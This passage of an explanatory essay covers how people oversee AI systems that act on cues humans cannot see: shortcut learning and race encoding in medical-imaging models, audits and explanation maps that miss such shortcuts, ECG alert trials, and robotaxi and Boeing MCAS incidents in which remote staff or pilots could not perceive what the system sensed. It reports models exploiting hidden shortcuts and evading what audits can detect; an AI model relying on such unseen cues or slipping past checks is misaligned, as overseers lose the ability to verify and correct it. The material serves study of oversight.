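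Another possible source of the signal is the view, the direction from which the machine takes the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to recognising race. If a hospital uses one view more often for some groups than for others, the view becomes a clue to race. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race when all their training images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Technical settings probably strengthen the signal, but neither they nor the grey levels explain an AUC above 0.9.

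### Recognising, encoding and using race

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognise race, and warned that this creates a serious risk for diagnostic models. But a model trained only to diagnose disease may not encode race in its internal features. Even if it does, it may not use that information to make diagnoses, just as it may not use information about a scanner or hospital.

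To measure encoding, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease and then froze it, so that its features could no longer change. They trained a small classifier to predict race from those features. Its AUC was 0.64 on new images from the same hospital and 0.62 on images from another, far below what networks trained to recognise race can achieve. The two researchers had already taken several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views, so a less careful model might encode more. (Their main aim was to see whether preprocessing the images would lower the figure.)

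Some of this encoding may arise without diagnostic training. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues, who compared diagnostic models with a network trained on ImageNet and found that they encoded race to a similar degree. Any image-processing network may therefore pick up some information about race from an X-ray, just as it picks up brightness or contrast.

Glocker and colleagues found larger differences between racial groups in a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), the features related to disease detection differed significantly between Asian and Black patients and between men and women.

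Whether an audit finds a shortcut also depends on the detection method. Cajas and colleagues built a toolkit of more than 20 ways to detect shortcuts in a model's features, and tested most of them on artificial data as well as X-rays. Three methods reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. Of the ten other methods used on the X-ray models, only two to four detected race in the models' features. Agreement between several methods is better evidence than any one result, if the methods don't all make the same mistake.

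The hardest question is whether a model uses race in its diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of a side marker by swapping it, but nobody knows which pixels to change to alter only the signal for race, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Cajas and colleagues cite work in which models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. This is consistent with the models using that information, but something else, such as the choice of training data, could have increased both the encoding and the gaps.

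### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Differences in error rates are the main reason to suspect that diagnoses depend on race. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often models classified patients as healthy when their records listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from one American hospital, this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and people with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. In general, groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. If the models had simply been less accurate for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common.

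A model that gives one group lower scores overall will produce this pattern. A diagnostic model usually gives each image a score and reports disease if the score reaches a threshold. In the invented example below, each person in group B scores 10 points higher than their counterpart in group A, and the threshold is 48 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five healthy patients | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
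| Scores of five ill patients | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 |
| AUC within the group | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Healthy patients wrongly reported as ill | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ill patients detected | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The model ranks patients equally well within each group, so the AUCs are the same. But the shared threshold gives group B more false alarms and group A more missed disease. Raising group B's threshold to 58 would make both rates equal across the groups without changing the model.

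Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether real models follow this pattern. They built 117 chest X-ray models by pairing each of nine existing image encoders with each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fracture. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier calculates a score. They repeated the tests with 299 more models, based on 22 encoders that they had trained further on X-rays and one with random settings. Data on race were available from two hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR and a similar collection called CheXpert.

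None of the 299 models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. However, the false-positive rate, the share of images without a finding that a model wrongly flags, differed significantly in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. None of the original 117 models had a significant difference in AUC either, but the false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 of them on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. Across these 117, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR and 6 on CheXpert.

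Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50% of images for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would think the model worked better for Hispanic patients.

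Equal AUCs do not prove that a model does not use race. If a model recognised race and added 10 points to the score of everyone in group B, the order of patients within that group would stay the same, so the group's AUC would not change, but its error rates at the shared threshold would. A model that did not use race could also produce equal AUCs and different error rates if the groups differed in age or in the view hospitals used for their X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same view, and still found significant differences in false-positive rate in 88 of the 117 models. Age and view are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the groups may differ in other ways, such as severity of illness.

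Training choices had little effect on the gaps. They remained when the researchers trained encoders on equal numbers of images from each racial group, or removed words about race and sex from the training reports. The gaps were just as large with the random encoder, which was untrained. This suggests that they can arise even when the encoder has learned nothing about patients. It does not rule out a signal related to race, because a classifier using the encoder's features could still have picked up simple image properties, such as brightness.

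On MIMIC-CXR, a difference in AUC between groups typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so smaller differences could have gone undetected. Lotfinia and colleagues state that they did not show the groups' AUCs to be equal.

They also show that an audit can easily report a difference that isn't real. When they combined patients from all the hospitals, the race difference in AUC became significant in 40 of the 117 models, although it was not significant in any model within either hospital. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Counting several X-rays of one patient as independent evidence caused another error. They shuffled the race labels among patients so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that counted images still reported a difference in false-positive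 rate 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that accounted for repeated images.

Setting a separate threshold for each group might reduce the gaps, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, that the number of groups multiplies when race is combined with age and sex, and that people do not always report their race consistently. Lotter instead set a separate threshold for each view, which reduced a difference between racial groups in how often disease was missed, without the model's user needing to know anyone's race.

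### When the map points to the right place

The audits described so far depend heavily on AUCs and error rates. Many researchers also use explanation maps to check whether a model relies on the relevant part of an image. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of evidence on chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

The X-ray models were trained on whole images, on images with the lungs masked out, or on images showing only the lungs. All the models trained with a rectangle covering the lungs did much better than guessing on new images masked in the same way. Their lowest AUC across the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. The patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view alone gave an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so they do not explain the whole result.

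Models trained on whole images also performed better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. The comparison slightly understates how much the lungs matter, because masks can cut off relevant tissue at their edges and create unnatural outlines. Performance improved considerably when the researchers used a rectangle instead of an exact outline to show the lungs.

To check whether the remaining parts contained legitimate signs of disease, Sourget and colleagues gave masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs. This suggests that the models mostly used cues a doctor would not use, although other specialists might see signs that this resident missed.

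Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The relevant sign is the size of the hollow in the disc compared with the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. Models given only the disc from retinal photographs reached an AUC of 0.78, while those given everything except the disc scored 0.58 or less. An explanation map for an image with glaucoma also highlighted the disc. These results initially seemed to show a model working properly, but they do not establish whether it used the relative size of the hollow or just the size of the disc.

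Sourget and colleagues therefore made the cut-out around the disc slightly larger in the images with glaucoma, and the AUC of the models trained on discs alone rose to a perfect 1.0. The hollow and the disc had not changed, so these models must have been using the size of the visible area. The test does not prove that a model trained on whole photographs makes the same mistake, but neither its AUC nor a map highlighting the disc would show whether it did.

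The maps came from SHAP, a method that divides an image into small regions, covers different combinations of them and measures how the model's output changes. It then scores each region by its contribution to the output. This can show that the disc matters, but not whether the model used its size, its colour or the hollow inside it. SHAP also explains one image at a time, so it may miss a pattern across a whole collection, such as the noise from a particular scanner.

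Maps work better when the shortcut is a recognisable object. For some patients with enlarged hearts, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker, which often accompanies heart disease but does not enlarge the heart. In X-rays with the lungs removed, it highlighted areas near the edge of the image where Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the model's choice. A supervisor could look for pacemakers in other images, but would not know what to look for at those edges.

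### Predicting beer drinking from knees

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks probably relied on differences in X-ray equipment and between clinical sites, and the researchers did not think that knees reveal what people eat and drink. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

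Attempts to remove these shortcuts had little success, because a network prevented from using one pattern would learn another that it had not used before. An auditor who removes one shortcut and finds that the AUC has barely changed may conclude that the shortcut did not matter, when the new network has learned another pattern in its place.

An auditor can look for shortcuts without naming them in advance by testing whether a model can predict something the images should not reveal. If it can, the collection contains some pattern linked to the answer. But the auditor must be confident that the images contain no real sign of the answer, which is not always easy to judge. Drinking habits, for example, may be related to age, sex or weight, which can affect a knee. Before networks learned to recognise race, most radiologists would have considered it a suitable target for this test too.

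Every other audit also needs some prior knowledge. Sourget and colleagues had to know where signs of disease should appear in the chest X-rays, although they did not need to name a shortcut. For their glaucoma test, they had to suspect that the model relied on the size of the disc. A filter can reveal that a model depends on fine detail, but someone still has to work out what the detail is.

Comparing groups requires a record of which group each patient belongs to. Users of the toolkit built by Cajas and colleagues must likewise supply labels for sex, race or any other possible shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues used chest X-rays from six public collections, only two of which provide patients' race. An auditor who suspected a racial difference in errors could not test for it in the other four.

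## Clinical trials that judge a model by patient outcomes

Unlike many audits, a clinical trial can test a model without anyone having to guess which cue it uses. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive care with or without the model's advice, then count the diagnoses or deaths in each group. A difference too large to be chance means the advice affected those outcomes, even if no clinician can explain the model's predictions. Several large trials of this kind have now tested electrocardiogram (ECG) models.

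### A weak heart in an ordinary trace

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for about ten seconds. It does not directly measure how well the heart pumps. Doctors measure that with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction. This is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and most of the trials described here count 50% or less as low. People with a low ejection fraction often have no symptoms, and early treatment can help them, but scanning everyone would cost too much.

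Cardiologists know some ECG signs of the diseases that weaken a heart, but those signs are not enough to diagnose a low ejection fraction, as Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*. For *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia and colleagues trained a network on ECGs paired with ejection fractions from scans, so nobody had to point out signs in the traces. The network detected ejection fractions of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93, including in patients whose traces looked unremarkable to experts.

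The scan does the same job as tugging on the robot's connector. It uses sound instead of electrical signals, so a fault in the ECG machine would not affect it. But it does not show which cue the network uses. Networks can also predict a patient's age and sex from an ECG in ways that experts cannot explain, and some of this network's accuracy may come from that.

Among patients with normal scans, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely as the others to develop a weak heart later. The network may have picked up early damage, or just age and other general risks. Either way, a doctor who dismissed every alert with a normal scan as a mistake would miss some useful warnings.

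### What doctors did with the alerts

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a trial called EAGLE, which randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to receive a neural network's results or to work as usual. During routine care, the teams took ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. When the network flagged a patient, the doctor received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Doctors who neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so got a reminder, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

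Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the usual-care group, about five more patients per thousand. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.01 to 1.61.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital, all under the care of non-cardiologists. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. In both trials the network also classified the usual-care group's ECGs without showing doctors the results, so researchers can compare how doctors treated similar patients with and without an alert.

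| Patients flagged by the network | EAGLE, usual care | EAGLE, alerts | Taiwan, usual care | Taiwan, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 664 | 692 | 583 | 629 |
| Share scanned | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| Share newly diagnosed | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Share of scans that found a low ejection fraction | about 38% | about 39% | 20.2% | 34.2% |

(The EAGLE figures in the last row are calculated from the two rows above, assuming that every diagnosis came from a scan.)

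The EAGLE alerts worked by getting more of the flagged patients scanned. Each scan was about as likely to find a weak heart as without the alerts, so doctors had not become better at choosing which of these patients to scan. About half of the flagged patients in the alert group still had no scan. In the usual-care group, where doctors did not see the flags, they scanned 38% of flagged patients, compared with 18% of patients overall. They evidently had other reasons to suspect many of the same people, so the network's signal partly overlapped with what doctors could already see.

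In the Taiwan trial, doctors who received alerts scanned a smaller share of flagged patients than doctors who didn't, yet found more with a low ejection fraction. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerted doctors chose more carefully whom to scan, often with a cardiologist's help. They consulted one for 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% without alerts. Consultations can't fully explain the result, because even among flagged patients who had none, the share of scans that found a low ejection fraction was 32% with alerts and 18% without. The researchers decided to analyse consultations only after seeing the main results, so this account is tentative.

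The Taiwanese trial also departed from its registered plan, which was to count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days in 84,000 patients. The researchers instead counted fractions of 50% or less over 30 days at one hospital, and updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the study period ended. They disclose the change and give clinical reasons for it. The change matters because the alerts did not help find the weakest hearts. Scans of flagged patients found an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 15 patients with alerts and 17 without.

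Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with one in Nigeria. They estimate that doctors make one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in the table. The low rating is easier to defend, because the doctors in all three trials knew which patients had the network's help. The Nigerian protocol also gave every woman in the AI group an echocardiogram at the start, so that group would probably have had more diagnoses even if the network had been useless.

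A diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care, and neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was large or long enough to show that it did. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with alerts and 4.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that a newer trial, HEART-AI, has the number of diagnoses and the time to a scan as its main outcomes, so it will not settle the question either.

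### Alerts for patients likely to die

Several of the same Taiwanese researchers had already measured deaths directly. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used a network that estimates a patient's risk of dying from any cause based on an ECG. No scan can confirm this estimate at the time, so the doctor has to decide without an independent check whether to act on it.

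The trial randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients under 39 doctors to have alerts or not. The system warned the doctor when a patient scored higher than 95% of people in earlier research, as roughly one in ten did. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

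Most of the benefit was among the high-risk patients, as we would expect if the alerts caused it. Their hazard ratio was 0.69, and those with alerts received more intensive care. Deaths from heart disease in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but there were so few of these deaths that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced mortality.

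This is stronger evidence of benefit than a count of diagnoses, but the upper end of the main confidence interval is close to 1, the value for no effect. Many of the researchers may also profit from use of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so a repeat by an independent group would be very useful.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the network's cue. The network's scores were correlated with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score, all of which a doctor can look up. An alert based on those figures alone might have flagged many of the same patients. Even alerts on randomly chosen patients might have saved some lives by making doctors look again. The trial compared the network's alerts only with no alerts. Comparing them with these simpler alerts would show what the invisible part of the cue adds. And because the same doctors treated both groups, they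 may have given some patients more attention by giving others less, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Doctors may also act sooner on an alert without treating more people. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* describes a randomized trial of alerts for dangerous potassium levels, which a blood test can confirm. The share of patients treated for high potassium was about the same with and without alerts (8.0% and 7.7%). But among patients the model had correctly flagged, 69.1% were treated within three hours with alerts, compared with 41.6% without.

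### When doctors stop using the model

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG. Three algorithms then check for signs of a low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with about 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes or continue as usual. Practices with the stethoscopes did not detect more heart failure. Their detection rate was 0.94 times that of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

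The doctors recorded only 12,725 examinations among some 700,000 patients. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers explains that use declined over time in some practices because the device added extra steps and did not work well with the electronic records. Doctors diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the stethoscope as in patients they did not. That comparison is weak evidence for the device, because doctors probably used it on people they were already worried about.

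Frequent false alarms can also make doctors stop responding. Lin and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computer alerts. In a trial of a network that alerts doctors to a type of heart attack needing urgent treatment, 89.5% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12.9% for an older automated system. The median time to treatment fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Lin and colleagues think the low rate of false alarms encouraged cardiologists to respond even late at night. Doctors who cannot see a network's cue can still learn from experience how often its alerts are right.

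### Risk scores from normal mammograms

Breast cancer risk scores are harder to check, because the event they predict may be years away. In 2019, Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* described a network that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. Constance Lehman, a radiologist, and Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist, built it with mammograms from about 40,000 women. On a test set of about 4,000 of them, it predicted cancer substantially better than the standard risk model.

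In that retrospective study, the researchers applied the network to old mammograms and checked which women had later developed cancer. This is a fair test of prediction if the women in the test set resemble those who will get scores in future. It can't show whether getting a high score helps a woman, because nobody received a score in time to act on it. Raat and Evans's experiment with filtered mammograms makes it plausible that normal-looking images contain real early signs of cancer, but a network could also be using breast density, a known risk factor that radiologists can see.

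A trial could offer extra scans to women with high scores and compare how many advanced cancers develop with and without the offer. It would need many women and several years, and the hospital might replace both its X-ray machines and the network before it ended.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of how it helps. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation, as long as doctors use a model only for the task it was tested on.

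Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that present methods cannot reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient. With a heat map, for example, people must guess what mattered about the highlighted area, as in the glaucoma experiments. They recommend thorough validation instead of relying on such explanations. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in Undark that researchers often pick whichever explanatory picture matches their expectations.

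Cynthia Rudin, also a computer scientist, agrees that such explanations are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. She argues that developers should build models that people can follow from the start (concept bottleneck models are one attempt), and that these are often as accurate as black box models, or nearly so.

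Whether interpretable models are less accurate with ECGs is an empirical question. Lin and colleagues report a comparison in which doctors recognised 28.7% of cases of thickened heart muscle from the ECG, while a network recognised 49.6% with a similar rate of false alarms. This suggests that the usual visible signs leave out useful information. It does not refute Rudin, because the network was compared with doctors and not with the best interpretable model that someone could build.

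Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will become more reliable than doctors. Doctors would then have a duty to follow them, much as a general practitioner defers to a specialist. But a doctor who does not know the reasons for a system's verdict cannot discuss them with the patient, which undermines the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together.

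This objection is weaker when a second test comes between the alert and the treatment. A doctor can tell a patient that a program flagged the ECG and that a harmless scan will show whether the heart is weak, and can then base any discussion of drugs on the scan. With a mortality alert or a five-year cancer score, the doctor can explain how often such scores have been right, but has no separate finding about this patient.

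### What can change after a trial

The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a factory can make the same aspirin tablet for every hospital, but an ECG network's input depends on the local machines and its results depend on the local patients. Even when a network detects disease equally well everywhere, the share of its alerts that are correct can vary between hospitals. Lin and colleagues list one network that detected 92.6% of outpatients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly cleared 93.8% of the others, but only 6.9% of its alerts were correct.

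Those figures imply that about 0.5% of the outpatients had the condition. Among 10,000 outpatients, 50 would have it, and the network would flag 46 of them. It would also flag 6.2% of the other 9,950, or about 617 people, so only 46 of its 663 alerts (about 7%) would be correct. If 10% of the patients had the condition instead, about 62% of the alerts would be correct. A hospital that moves a network from its heart clinic to general screening should therefore expect many more false alarms.

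The network's accuracy can also fall in a new population. Lin and colleagues describe a model that predicts death within five years. It wrongly flagged about 24% of the people who survived at the hospital that supplied its training data, compared with about 67% in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. The proportion of people who die does not directly affect this figure, so the scores must have meant something different in the new population. External validation revealed this problem, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places.

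London's position therefore requires hospitals to keep measuring after a trial ends. In Undark, the physician Isaac Kohane says his biggest worry is that nobody knows how often these models are wrong over time. To check a network that detects low ejection fraction, a hospital could scan a random sample of patients each year, including some the network had not flagged. If it scanned only flagged patients, it would not learn how many cases the network missed.

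A mortality alert is harder to monitor. If a doctor responds to a correct alert and saves the patient, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so the network will seem less accurate the better its alerts work. A hospital could avoid this by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify once a trial has shown that alerts save lives.

These changes can affect an interpretable model too, since a rule based on heart rate and age can fail in a new population. But staff could see which inputs had changed and work out what to adjust. With the ECG network, they could detect a fall in accuracy but might not know why it had happened. Rudin's case is therefore strongest when no independent test can promptly check a model's verdict, and London's when a cheap and safe test can.

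### What the law requires clinicians to see

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software, and that it does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. A neural network that analyses ECGs is therefore a device, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove conditions set by law.

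To sell a device, a company generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective for a stated use, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company does not have to show that a clinician can understand how the device reached each conclusion. A model can avoid device regulation only if the basis for its conclusions can be reviewed, and the law relies on evidence about performance when nobody can review that basis.

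Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

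Article 14 does not require the overseer to perceive the cue behind a model's output. A doctor who receives a low-ejection-fraction alert can order a scan and use the result to decide whether to override the alert. A doctor who receives a mortality alert can also override it, but has little to go on in deciding whether to do so.

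## Field records of machines and animals that sense more than their handlers

A doctor who receives an alert usually has time to order a scan or call a colleague, but someone overseeing a vehicle may have only seconds. The evidence on how well they do comes mostly from accident investigations, recalls and court cases instead of randomized trials. For driverless cars, an airliner and detection dogs, there are unusually full records of what the agent sensed and what people could see at the time.

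### Driverless cars and their remote staff

A lidar unit returns a cloud of points, each with a direction, a distance and usually a brightness. Radar returns fewer and coarser points, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, and it copes better with rain and fog. Software combines these points with camera images, sorts them into objects such as cars and pedestrians, and predicts where each object will go. (Some companies rely mainly on cameras.)

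Remote staff usually see only part of what the car senses. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, said in 2024 that its staff can view live camera images and a three-dimensional drawing of the car's surroundings as the software interprets them. If the software has missed a person, that person won't appear in the drawing, so staff would have to notice them in the camera images.

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes, and a law firm investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

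The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had been tracking her for about half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. It braked only a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles per hour.

The software used the positions of objects it had tracked just before the impact to infer which side of the car had been hit. At that moment the lidar sensors could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to treat the car's position as unacceptable.

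| Seconds after the car hit the woman | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| About 5 | Remote staff connected to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel speeds triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

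The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. It finally stopped the car because it treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction, without recognising that someone was trapped.

The software misread the evidence, and the remote staff got useful information too late. According to notes from interviews that Cruise held about a week later, one of them had seen the woman land on the car's hood and had heard bumps, while another had seen the car already pulling over. The law firm could not interview either of them. A person could have known without lidar that the car should stay where it was. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

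People also missed the dragging in the recording. The full video combined nine camera views, and only one showed the dragging clearly. A Cruise executive who helped present the video to the San Francisco mayor's office said she did not notice it. Staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" in meetings with regulators, and did not point out the dragging even when poor internet connections interrupted playback. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

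Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to collisions. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. A Waymo car seems to have behaved more like this in Santa Monica, where it hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But that collision was easier to interpret because the student got up and walked away.

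Waymo described its remote assistance in a February 2026 letter, which Senator Markey's office published in *company responses to rao letter* (2026). About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, an agent answers within seconds, and the car can reject the answer. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. This resembles the design that Koopman criticises, although how safe such a design is depends on what the car checks before it moves.

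Human advice can also make a machine's decision worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings do not establish what was on the agent's screen, so it is unclear whether the agent lacked the information or misread it.

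All the companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A car can reject bad advice only if it has good evidence of its own that the advice is wrong, and it is least likely to have that evidence in the ambiguous situations where it asks for help.

Waymo had already tried to fix a related problem, in which its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then continued. The company attributed this to a software issue. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Waymo issued a formal recall in December. But most of the incidents known to the US road safety regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished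 the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator is now investigating whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A plane's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side of the nose, that measure this angle. When the measured angle was too high in certain conditions, software called MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. The case is relevant because MCAS acted on a measurement that most crews did not have. However, engineers wrote its rules, so no training process could have taught it to exploit what pilots could not see.

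As first designed, MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes on any flight. Pilots could read the angle of attack only if their airline had bought an optional display. A warning that the two vanes disagreed was meant to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on planes with that display. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When a vane failed, the control column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed, and the nose kept dropping, but these signs did not show that a single faulty vane was the cause.

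Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report that the left angle-of-attack vane had been reading 21 degrees too high because it was miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS, an automated flight control function, relied on that one sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The investigators listed this reliance as a contributing factor, along with the lack of a warning that the left and right vanes disagreed. The warning could also have helped mechanics find the fault after the plane's previous flight.

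On that previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault in the same plane. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, without knowing what had gone wrong. Supervisors can therefore sometimes correct an agent without perceiving the signal it acts on, if they recognise the bad behaviour in time and have a way to stop it.

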